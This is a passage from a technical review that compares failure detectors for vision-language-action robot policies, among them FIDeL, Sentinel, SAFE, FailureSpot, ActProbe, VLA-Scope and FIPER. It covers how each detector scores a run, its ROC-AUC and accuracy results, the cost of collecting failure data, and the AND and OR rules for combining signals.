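Here $c_t(p,p^*)$ is the distance between stored patch $p$ at time $t$ and current patch $p^*$, relative to the usual spread of the features. The weights $\gamma$ are how much of one patch is matched to the other, and every patch counts equally. This matching is called optimal transport because it resembles moving goods between warehouses at the lowest cost. Taking the minimum over $t$ lets the robot work faster or slower than the people who demonstrated the task.

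In a simplified example, an image has two patches, and the demonstrations show a cup on the left and bare table on the right. If the cup now stands on the right, comparing each patch with the one in the same place would flag both as abnormal. Optimal transport instead matches cup with cup and table with table, so the score is 0. FIDeL therefore tolerates small shifts, but it could also miss an object that the robot has put in the wrong place. It may also miss an error when the robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, because each image resembles some moment in a correct demonstration. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

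When enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL passes the current image to Qwen 2.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. The VLM also gets a task description, the best-matching demonstration image, and a heatmap of the unusual regions. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

FIDeL needs only successful demonstrations, at most a few dozen per task. Rolland and colleagues tested it on two sets of recordings. The first is BotFails, a dataset they collected for this purpose, in which people remotely control a robot arm to perform ten household and industrial tasks. It includes both harmless anomalies and real failures. In the second set, a learned policy solders on its own.

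The first stage alone separated normal from abnormal frames with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on the soldering task, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for logpZO. STAC scored 0.54 on soldering and could not run on BotFails because a person, rather than a policy, chose the actions.

When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal, the first stage's true negative rate on soldering fell by 23 percentage points. The VLM recovered part of this loss, and they report a true positive rate of 85.8% and a true negative rate of 74.8% for the complete detector. On BotFails, the detector was about 17% more accurate than existing methods.

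But these rates apply to single frames, not whole rollouts. A true negative rate of 74.8% means FIDeL raises an alarm on about a quarter of the frames that show no failure. If those errors were independent, only about 5% of successful rollouts with ten frames would finish without a false alarm. The real share is probably higher, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are likely to occur together. FIDeL would still need a rule for combining results across frames before it could be used to stop a robot.

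### Slow answers, hidden contact and late alarms

Seligmann and colleagues consider VLMs unsuitable for detecting unknown failures quickly. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond in the Sentinel experiments. If the monitor queried it halfway through a 24-second Close Box rollout, the response would typically arrive 2 seconds after the rollout ended. The detection times that Agia and colleagues report seem to exclude this delay. On familiar Cover Object scenes, for example, GPT-4o's first alarm came at 5.6 seconds on average, much sooner than a response could usually have arrived.

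Agia and colleagues reply that the failures they assign to the VLM develop slowly, while STAC handles the urgent ones. This is convincing for a stalled robot, which can wait 14 seconds without doing harm, but less so for a robot smoothly carrying a hot pan to the wrong place, since Sentinel leaves that kind of failure to the VLM too. CycleVLA and FIDeL reduce the number of queries but don't make each answer faster. Rolland and colleagues point out that FIDeL can also slow down if its first stage raises too many alarms.

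Cameras may also miss the small contact errors that determine whether many manipulation tasks succeed. A loose grip can look the same as a firm one until the object slips. In Close Box, GPT-4o detected 88% of failures in the test where most were task progression failures, but 77% in the test where most were erratic failures, which Agia and colleagues describe as visually more subtle. More views help in principle. AHA uses every available camera, and CycleVLA's wrist camera can show whether the gripper is aligned with an object. But neither system gives its VLM force measurements, so the VLM cannot detect a problem that can only be felt until it has a visible effect.

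A VLM may detect a failure too late to prevent it. In the 24-second Close Box task, GPT-4o raised its first alarm after about 21 seconds on average, and Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. CycleVLA partly addresses this problem by consulting the VLM shortly before the end of each subtask, when a misaligned peg may already be visible but has not yet jammed. This works only if the error is visible at that moment, and an error early in a subtask can go unchecked until the subtask is nearly over. Reversing the robot's movements also cannot repair anything the robot has broken.

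### Zero-shot and fine-tuned judges

Sentinel, CycleVLA and FIDeL all use zero-shot VLMs, which judge a run without any examples of failure. Agia writes in his dissertation that this kind of monitoring requires neither failure data nor task-specific supervision. Even the extra prompts for Cover Object contain only successful examples.

However, the prompts can still include information about how the policy fails. For the real chair-pushing task, the description adds that the chair should not rotate to the left or right, and this rotation is how the policy tends to fail. The VLM detected nine of ten failures in this task. The hint may have helped, and a prompt could not include such a hint for a failure that nobody had anticipated.

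Fine-tuned VLMs usually need examples of failure, often many. Agia and colleagues cite an earlier model for judging whole episodes that required around 100,000 human-labelled trajectories. Simulating failures with FailGen avoids both the labelling and the danger of making a real robot fail, but the training data then includes only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the seven kinds of failure in its training data, and suggest collecting more varied failures by running large pretrained policies in simulation.

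## Detectors trained on examples of failure

A supervised failure detector can be a very small network trained on the policy's own embeddings or actions from labelled rollouts. Training and running one takes less compute than fine-tuning and running a VLM.

*SAFE* argues for training detectors on failures because VLAs are generalists that often succeed at new tasks, and a detector trained only on successes tends to flag those new successes as failures. The detector also has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on, since it is impractical to collect rollouts and build a separate detector for every new instruction.

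That is possible only if failures in different tasks have something in common. To check this, the researchers took embeddings from π0-FAST on the ten long LIBERO tasks and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that arranges vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Failed rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". One rollout entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot. t-SNE was not given failure labels, so the grouping was already present in the embeddings.

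The pattern was less clear for the other policies. OpenVLA's failures form many small clusters because the robot tends to freeze in different positions. In tests on a real robot, where the 13 tasks were more varied, successes and failures overlap on the map. A trained detector may still find differences that a two-dimensional map cannot show, but a single failure zone seems to depend on the policy having one typical way of failing.

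### How SAFE computes its score

SAFE takes its features from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into tokens or a velocity. Each prediction produces many feature vectors, for example one per token. SAFE reduces them to one embedding $e_t$ by taking the first, the last, the average, or the first and last together, whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks.

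There are two versions of the detector. SAFE-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with two layers here, to turn each embedding into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the network and $\sigma$ squashes its output into the range from 0 to 1. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed rollout and $y_i = 0$ for a successful one, training minimises

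$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big]$$

The loss is lowest when every step of a failed rollout gets a 1 and every step of a successful rollout gets a 0. Suppose a failed rollout has three steps, and the network gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. They would be 1, 2 and 3 if every step got a 1, so the loss is the sum of the shortfalls, 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.5. The first score counts toward all three totals and the last toward only one, so the loss is most sensitive to the scores of the earliest steps, when the robot is most likely to be doing fine.

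SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of earlier steps forward in time. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and its loss weights all steps equally:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \big]$$

(The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would reward wrong answers.) Both versions label every step with the whole rollout's outcome, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

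For LIBERO, the researchers randomly picked seven of the ten tasks as seen tasks and kept the other three as unseen. The detector trained on 60% of the seen-task rollouts, or 210 per policy. π0 succeeded in 85% of its rollouts overall and OpenVLA in 54%, so the training set probably contained only about 30 failures for π0 and nearly 100 for OpenVLA.

### What the SAFE comparison measures

The table gives the average ROC-AUC over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark.

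| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cosine nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |

It would be easy to read this as a win for supervised detectors over success-only ones, but all five detectors in the table learned from failures. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the embeddings from successful rollouts, $E_{\text{succ}}$, and from failed ones, $E_{\text{fail}}$, and compares the distances to both:

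$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}})$$

For both logpZO and RND, the researchers trained one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the failure model's score from the success model's. An embedding equally far from all known successes and failures now scores about 0, whereas the original versions, trained only on successes, would probably raise an alarm. The table therefore compares five ways of using the same labels.

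SAFE-MLP's average lead over nearest neighbours on unseen tasks comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP scored 0.85 and nearest neighbours scored 0.71. On LIBERO, the lead averages less than 0.01 over the three policies. SimplerEnv has only one unseen task per robot in each split, and the results there varied by about 0.1 depending on which task was unseen.

The scores on seen tasks may be inflated too, because the metric appears to pool rollouts from different tasks. With one of the SimplerEnv robots, the policy succeeded in 88% of attempts to put an eggplant in a basket but in only 43% of attempts to stack a cube. A detector that recognised the task and gave every rollout that task's failure rate as its score would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.73 across the robot's four tasks, even though it could not tell successful attempts from failed ones within a task. The right-hand column is the better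 test because memorised failure rates don't help on unseen tasks.

### Which moments of a failed run count as failure

A robot that drops a carrot just before reaching the bowl has behaved normally for most of the run, but SAFE trains its detector to treat every step of that run as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, argue that these wrong labels blur the line between normal and failing behaviour. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also uses only rollout labels but draws a weaker conclusion from them: the worst moment of a failed rollout should score higher than the worst moment of a successful one. For a failed rollout $f$ and a successful rollout $g$, the loss is

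$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{g}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the required margin. If $m$ is 0.5 and the scores peak at 0.7 in the failed rollout and 0.4 in the successful one, the loss is 0.2. The other steps of the failed rollout can keep low scores at no cost.

A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the score within each failed rollout, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after that point to exceed the average before it by a margin. Alone, this loss gave a balanced accuracy of only about 0.6 on LIBERO, because the sharpest rise is not very informative until the first loss has shaped the scores. The first loss alone reached 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.86 for π0, and adding the second raised these to 0.84 and 0.89.

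On unseen LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.71 for π0.5, compared with 0.64 for SAFE-MLP. A nearest-neighbour detector that also had failure examples reached 0.70, so the advantage over simpler methods is not always large.

Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of the labels. When they gave every step its rollout's label as a control, balanced accuracy fell by 19 percentage points for both policies. But their control detector scored only about 0.65 for OpenVLA, whereas SAFE-MLP, which labels steps the same way, averaged 0.80, so something else must have hurt the control. SAFE-MLP also puts the most weight on the early steps, where wrong labels are most likely, and still beat SAFE-LSTM on the unseen tasks of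 all three policies. Wrong labels probably do some harm, but Hide-and-Seek's lead over SAFE-MLP on LIBERO, 4 to 5 points averaged over seen and unseen tasks, is a more realistic estimate of its gain than 19 points.

Another option is to pay for a few precise labels. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, train a detector on VLA embeddings in two stages:

1. A formula gives every step a rough label between 0 and 1. The label rises with the disagreement between successive action chunks and with the size of the movements. The detector learns to predict it from the embeddings.
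2. The detector picks out the rollouts about which it is least certain, and a person marks the steps at which the robot is failing. The detector then trains on these labels.

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the predicted failure probability $p_t$, averaged over the $T$ steps of the rollout:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[-p_t\log p_t - (1-p_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

A detector that always predicts 0.5 has the highest possible uncertainty. The labelling budget was 15% of either the training rollouts (roughly 14) or all rollouts on seen tasks (roughly 23); the paper describes it both ways.

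Ma and colleagues trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven. On these unseen tasks, the MLP version of FailureSpot had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 for π0 and 0.83 for π0-FAST, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for SAFE-MLP. For OpenVLA it scored 0.50, no better than chance. They suggest this is because OpenVLA predicts one step at a time, and without overlapping chunks the formula loses its consistency signal.

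The rough labels are a questionable part of the method. After the first stage alone, the detector scored 0.30 on unseen tasks with π0, so it usually ranked successes as more likely to fail than actual failures. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp while its plans stay consistent. A reversed ranking is still informative, and the second stage may only have had to flip it. When the first stage used ordinary rollout labels instead, the final score fell to 0.73 for π0 but stayed at 0.83 for π0-FAST. Choosing the rollouts for labelling at random gave 0.75 for π0 and 0.72 for π0-FAST. The method's choice of rollouts therefore helped both policies, but the rough labels clearly helped only π0.

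Steps recorded after a failure may be of little use for recognising a run that is about to fail. Once a cup is on the floor, for example, the embeddings represent a run that has already failed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes everything after the start of the failure from the training data. Its detector, VLA-TuG, improved a measure of early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the best competing trained detector. This approach requires someone to mark the start of every failure, and the paper's dataset contains 3,180 annotated episodes.

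VLA-TuG also predicts what kind of failure is coming. An LSTM summarises the embeddings so far. One small network uses this summary to compute the failure score, and another uses it to assign a probability to each of ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen tasks, the three most probable kinds included the true one up to 44% more often than with a baseline that always guesses the most common kinds. This could help a robot choose a response, such as grasping again. A detector trained only on successes cannot learn these categories because its data contain no examples of them.

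Failure examples also make it possible to limit missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that meets two targets with high probability: a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures caught before they happen. On familiar kinds of data, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57 to 71% of the time for competing detectors. On unseen tasks, where a generalist policy most needs the guarantee, the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86% of cases, against 0 to 21% for the competitors. (The abstract gives the 86% for both targets, but the paper's list of contributions gives it only for false alarms.)

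### Actions instead of embeddings

Embeddings contain a lot of information about the scene, so a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the training tasks instead of failure. To avoid this, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, describe each prediction with just two numbers. The first is the temporal consistency error (TCE), the mean squared difference between the old and new plans over the $m$ steps they share. It measures much the same thing as STAC-Single. The second is the action chunk magnitude (ACM), the overall size of the $h$ actions in the new chunk:

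$$\text{TCE} = \frac{1}{mD}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert a_i^{\text{old}} - a_i^{\text{new}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{ACM} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{h}\lVert a_i^{\text{new}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in each action. Unusually large actions often precede a failure, because the policy is trying to correct a mistake. A network with only about 24,000 parameters receives both numbers, along with the share of the time limit that has passed and an embedding of the written instruction. Like SAFE, it trains with each rollout's label applied to all of that rollout's steps.

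Huang and colleagues measured ROC-AUC using only the first quarter of each rollout. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74 across four policy-benchmark combinations, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP. On seen tasks, ActProbe led by only about 0.01, which supports the view that embedding-based detectors overfit to their training tasks.

But the meaning of the two numbers depends on the task, so the detector needs information about what the robot is doing. A large movement may be normal for opening a door but a sign of failure for placing a cup. On tasks that involve opening doors and drawers, ActProbe scored 0.83 with the correct instruction, 0.71 with no instruction, and 0.49 with an instruction from a different category of task. ActProbe's lead was smaller in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where it scored 0.70 on unseen tasks with π0, compared with 0.68 for SAFE-MLP.

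### When the scene changes after training

A familiar task can also become difficult when the camera moves or the lighting changes. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested supervised detectors under seven kinds of change: background, camera position, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout, and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA failed in 649 of 1,400 rollouts on ten LIBERO tasks. Each detector was trained on nine tasks and tested on the tenth, with each task held out in turn.

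Their own detector, VLA-Scope, first predicts the kind of change from the initial image and instruction. It combines this prediction with 14 summaries of the robot's actions, such as how much they vary from step to step, and with the average of the policy's embeddings so far. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then computes a failure score from these inputs. The table gives the ROC-AUC after the robot has executed 30 and 60 actions.

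| Detector | After 30 actions | After 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ActProbe | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Embeddings were more useful here than the ActProbe results suggest. Removing them lowered VLA-Scope's score after 60 actions from 0.85 to 0.79, while removing the action summaries lowered it only to 0.83. Averaging the embeddings over time may help by smoothing out details of individual images. Used alone, the guessed kind of change scored 0.67, largely because some changes are much harder for the policy than others. OpenVLA failed in 78% of rollouts with a moved camera and 28% with a new layout.

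However, VLA-Scope would be much less impressive as an alarm. By the 60th action, its score had passed 0.5 at least once in 84% of the rollouts that later failed, but also in 51% of those that later succeeded. The ROC-AUC uses only the score at the 60th action, so it does not count these temporary false alarms.

All seven kinds of change also occurred in the training data, so the experiment tests new tasks under familiar changes. VLA-Scope would have to classify an eighth kind as one of these seven. Every failure predictor in the table was trained on failures under these changes, so the results do not show whether a detector trained only on successes would have done worse.

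Zhu and colleagues describe two related efforts. SAFE-CAST (Rajaprakash and colleagues, 2026) extends SAFE by adding examples with contrasting images or language to both training and calibration. Mahato and Ren (2026) train linear probes on OpenVLA to identify the steps that precede a failure. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the network's features, so it can work only if those features already indicate fairly directly that a failure is coming.

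### What labelled failures add

Comparing SAFE-MLP with STAC-Single, which needs no training, is one way to test whether the labels are worth having. Three of these studies ran both detectors. The table averages ROC-AUC over the combinations of policy and simulated benchmark in which both ran on seen and unseen tasks, and leaves out real robots. The figures from Huang and colleagues use only the first quarter of each rollout, so they are lower than they would be for whole rollouts.

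| Experiments | Tasks | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP | Newer supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | seen | 0.74 | 0.84 | – |
| *SAFE* | unseen | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | seen | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 (ActProbe) |
| Huang and colleagues | unseen | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 (ActProbe) |
| Ma and colleagues | seen | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 (FailureSpot) |
| Ma and colleagues | unseen | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 (FailureSpot) |

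On seen tasks, SAFE-MLP beat STAC-Single by 0.07 to 0.10 in all three studies. On unseen tasks, it was ahead in the paper that introduced it, behind in the second study and level in the third. Labelled failures therefore help reliably on the tasks they come from, but whether they help on other tasks depends on the detector. ActProbe and FailureSpot were still clearly ahead on unseen tasks, although their designers ran both evaluations, and FailureSpot also had labels for individual steps.

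ActProbe and STAC-Single both measure how consistent successive plans are, so ActProbe's lead of about 0.06 on unseen tasks is a rough estimate of how much training on failures adds to that signal. However, ActProbe also uses the instruction and the size of the actions.

Stronger success-only detectors narrow the gap further. Huang and colleagues reproduced FIPER, which combines ACE with RND on the policy's embeddings, for π0.5 on simulated kitchen tasks. FIPER scored 0.71 on unseen tasks and 0.67 on seen tasks, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for ActProbe. Rao and colleagues also found a small gap: accel, which uses no failure examples, nearly matched a SAFE-type detector.

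Park and colleagues' results favour supervision much more strongly. On unseen tasks, the best detector that used repeated sampling and no failure examples had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 for OpenVLA, 0.73 for π0 and 0.59 for π0.5, 12 to 16 points below Hide-and-Seek. The sampling-based detectors had ten samples per prediction, far fewer than STAC and ACE used in their original experiments. A zero-shot VLM also did worse than Hide-and-Seek with OpenVLA, at 0.71 against 0.84, but under a strict rule that classed a whole rollout as a failure if a single frame was judged to be one.

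These comparisons only partly support the original argument against success-only detectors, because that argument is about detectors that treat novelty as failure, and STAC-Single does not measure novelty. Failure labels also do not prevent overfitting. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the original formulation of logpZO fell from 0.71 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones, while SAFE-MLP fell further, from 0.75 to 0.64.

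### What it costs to collect failures

For its real-robot experiments, *SAFE* needed 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. Failures take longer to collect when the policy is better. Collecting 30 takes about 60 attempts if the policy fails half the time, and about 300 if it fails 10% of the time. People must also reset the scene after each attempt. Römer and colleagues object that provoking failures can be dangerous.

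The objection is weaker for VLAs because they often fail on new tasks. Anyone who tests or deploys one will collect failures without provoking them, and each rollout needs only a success or failure label. But these will mostly be common failures. A rare and dangerous failure may be missing from the data, and a supervised detector is not guaranteed to recognise it.

Labeling individual steps takes more work. Ma and colleagues went through the rollouts frame by frame to find where the robot first clearly went wrong and where it recovered, if it did. In their experiments, adding step labels improved the detector much more than adding rollouts with automatic labels. More rollout labels can help too. ActProbe improved steadily as its training data grew from 50 to 200 rollouts per task, while SAFE-MLP gained less.

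Detectors may also need retraining whenever the policy changes. The two robots in SimplerEnv used separately trained versions of the same VLA, whose embeddings differed so much that SAFE needed a separate detector for each. Fine-tuning a VLA on new data may well change its embeddings enough to require a new detector too. Action signals transfer somewhat better, since they do not depend on how a network represents the scene. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on rollouts of GR00T and applied it unchanged to π0.5, it scored between 0.58 and 0.70 depending on the task category, which is better than guessing but no better than STAC-Single usually scores without any training.

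## Whether an unfamiliar situation means failure, and how signals are combined

A detector trained without labelled failures cannot learn which unfamiliar scenes the policy can handle. If it treats them all as likely failures, the number of false alarms depends on how often the policy succeeds in those scenes. Adding a second signal may reduce that number.

### The four kinds of rollout

In Agia and colleagues' Close Box test, the policy succeeded with 41% of the unfamiliar boxes and failed with some familiar ones. The table groups the rollouts by whether the box was familiar and whether the policy succeeded, and gives the share of each group in which a detector raised an alarm. An ideal detector would score 0% in both success groups and 100% in both failure groups.

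| Detector | Familiar, succeeded | Familiar, failed | Novel, succeeded | Novel, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's embeddings | 2% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in a general vision network's embeddings | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 6% | 100% | 7% | 99% |

The first of these is almost a pure novelty detector. It flagged every novel rollout, whether it succeeded or failed, and missed three quarters of the failures with familiar boxes, although there were few such failures. The second row applies to both general networks tested, CLIP and ResNet. They caught the familiar failures, but only after an average of 16 to 18 seconds of a 24-second task. Elapsed time may explain these detections more than the scene does, because the detectors add up their scores over the rollout and a failing rollout runs until the time limit.

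Embedding distance also did well in Push-T, where Agia and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. Römer and colleagues took their Push-T rollouts from the same data, yet their three embedding scores reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.55 to 0.58. This difference may be partly because two of those scores use only current or recent observations, so they benefit less from failed rollouts being longer.

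Römer and colleagues give larger numbers for all four groups in their simulated tasks. Their novel scenes have resized blocks and moved targets in the sorting and stacking tasks, and T-shapes of other sizes and proportions in Push-T. The counts below are calculated from their reported success rates. The last column is for a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm exactly when the researchers altered the scene.

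| Task | Familiar, succeeded | Familiar, failed | Novel, succeeded | Novel, failed | Balanced accuracy of a perfect novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89 | 11 | 171 | 129 | 0.63 |
| Stacking | 120 | 80 | 216 | 384 | 0.59 |
| Push-T | 60 | 90 | 44 | 106 | 0.56 |

Across the three tasks, 41% of the novel rollouts succeeded and 40% of the familiar ones failed. In the sorting task, a hypothetical detector that flagged exactly the altered scenes would catch 129 of 140 failures but also flag 171 of 260 successes. Perfect knowledge of which scenes were altered would therefore predict failure only a little better than guessing.

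Real scores can do better because they respond to what happens during the rollout. Römer and colleagues expected a good score to be lowest in familiar successes, higher in novel successes, higher still in familiar failures, and highest in novel failures. The middle two groups are the real test, because a pure novelty score would reverse their order. Both RND-OE, their embedding score, and ACE, their entropy score, were clearly higher on average in familiar failures than in novel successes. For RND-OE, this is probably because a familiar scene that goes wrong can become more unfamiliar than one with resized blocks.

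The gap between successes and failures was generally smaller for the action scores than for the embedding scores. Römer and colleagues infer that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. But ACE classified whole rollouts better than RND-OE. Average scores don't reliably show how well a method detects failures, because a few extreme scores can raise the mean for failures without making the other failures easier to detect.

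### Two rules for combining signals

A detector with two signals can raise an alarm when both exceed their thresholds (the AND rule) or when either does (the OR rule). The better choice depends on whether the signals detect the same failures.

Suppose each signal detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes, and the false alarms are independent. AND then raises a false alarm on 1% of successes and OR on 19%. The share of failures detected depends on the overlap:

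| Overlap between the signals | AND detects | OR detects | AND, balanced accuracy | OR, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detect the same failures | 80% | 80% | 0.895 | 0.805 |
| Each detects every failure the other misses | 60% | 100% | 0.795 | 0.905 |

AND works better in the first case and OR in the second, although the individual signals are equally good in both. OR also requires signals that rarely raise false alarms, because it keeps every false alarm from either one.

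### Requiring both signals

FIPER combines RND-OE and ACE with the AND rule because each signal has a typical kind of false alarm. RND-OE may react to a novel scene that the policy can handle, and ACE may react to brief uncertainty in a run that is going well. FIPER ignores either signal unless both occur together. Similarly, FIDeL consults a VLM only about images that already look abnormal.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds at the same time. If the embedding score is above its threshold from the 10th to the 14th prediction and the action score from the 13th to the 18th, the alarm comes at the 13th. If the action score had crossed its threshold only at the 15th, there would be no alarm. Each score is a sum over recent predictions, 25 for one and 50 for the other, which makes the requirement less strict in practice. No rollout of the chair-pushing task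 lasts more than 22 predictions, so there both scores are running totals from the start of the rollout.

The table gives the averages over the five tasks.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| ACE alone | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| RND-OE alone | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

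FIPER has the highest balanced accuracy, but combining signals added little in simulation. Its accuracy was 0.66 in sorting, 0.73 in stacking and 0.71 in Push-T, all within 0.01 of ACE alone. In sorting, the imaginary novelty detector scored only slightly lower, at 0.63. Nearly all of the average gain over ACE comes from the two real tasks, which had 20 test rollouts each. Most of it comes from pushing the chair, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. Because that test had so few successful rollouts, the improvement amounts to about three or four fewer false alarms.

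Römer and colleagues also tested the OR rule with the same two scores, using three types of threshold. The loosest, which FIPER uses in the table above, sets a separate limit for each moment of the rollout.

| Rule | Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | loose, varies with time | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| AND | strict, varies with time | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
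| AND | strict, constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| OR | loose, varies with time | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| OR | strict, varies with time | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| OR | strict, constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

With the loose threshold, OR catches every failure but also flags 95% of successes, so it is almost useless. OR reacts more readily than AND and needs a stricter threshold, so it is fairer to compare the two at settings that detect about the same share of failures. OR with the constant threshold detects 93% of failures and AND with the loose threshold detects 91%, but OR flags 57% of successes and AND only 35%, so AND is clearly the better rule for these two signals.

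Römer and colleagues take the 91% as evidence that policy failures involve unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions at the same time. The false alarms weaken this argument. The OR rule, which needs only one of the two signals, flagged 95% of successes, and the AND rule, which needs both, flagged 35%. If the action half of FIPER flags about 44% of successes, as ACE does alone, the embedding half must flag at least 95 − 44 + 35 = 86% of them. A signal that fires in 86% of successes will also fire in most failures, whatever causes them. It will also seldom block an alarm from the action score, which would explain why FIPER and ACE performed almost identically in simulation.

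A weighted sum of the two normalised scores did no better and required choosing the weights for each task.

### Accepting either signal

Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does. Agia and colleagues designed the two detectors to catch different failures, which is when combining them with OR should help most.

Combining the signals with an OR rule did help in tests where most failures were task progression failures, such as stalling or drifting off course. STAC alone caught 44% of the failures and Sentinel caught 93%, while false alarms rose by only 7 percentage points. An AND rule would have lost this advantage, because it can never catch more failures than the weaker of its two signals.

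In the Close Box test, where most failures were erratic, STAC alone caught 99% of failures, so adding the VLM could help very little. Sentinel, which combines the two, caught all of them, but its true negative rate was 87%, compared with 94% for STAC alone, and its overall accuracy was 91%, compared with 96%. STAC raised false alarms on 6% of successes and the VLM on 9%. These rarely overlapped, so Sentinel raised false alarms on 13% of successes, close to the 15% it would have reached with no overlap.

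Combining the results of the two tests gives an estimate of when the VLM is worth adding. Adding it lowers the true negative rate by about 7 points in both tests. It raises the true positive rate by 1 point in the erratic failure test and by 49 points in the task progression failure test. Balanced accuracy therefore improves once more than about one failure in eight is a task progression failure. This estimate assumes that the rates carry over to a mixture of the two failure types, and that missed failure and false alarm rates matter equally.

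Agia and colleagues argue that their two detectors are easy to combine because both have a high true negative rate, but the VLM detector's rate depends on which VLM is used. With GPT-4o in Cover Object, combining the detectors with OR would have made Sentinel flag at least 95% of successful rollouts, however well STAC performed. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that OR can increase false alarms and suggest looking for more sophisticated ways to combine detectors.

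VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues, also uses OR. It combines the plan-consistency score ACC with the feature-distance score LLMD. The two complement each other because ACC works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, and LLMD works well when it retries endlessly.

To evaluate the combination without choosing thresholds, Seligmann and colleagues rank all the ACC scores and all the LLMD scores separately, then give each case the better of its two ranks. A rollout with the 3rd highest ACC score and the 40th highest LLMD score gets a combined rank of 3. The table shows averages on LIBERO-Plus for the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, and for their penalised detection time, where lower is better.

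| Policy and measure | ACC | LLMD | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, precision-recall area | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| X-VLA, penalised detection time | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| π0.5, precision-recall area | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, penalised detection time | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The combination was slightly less accurate than ACC alone for both policies. Its clearest benefit was on the detection-time measure for X-VLA, where it did best of all the detectors compared. LLMD can react before the robot's plans have been inconsistent for long enough to raise ACC's smoothed score.

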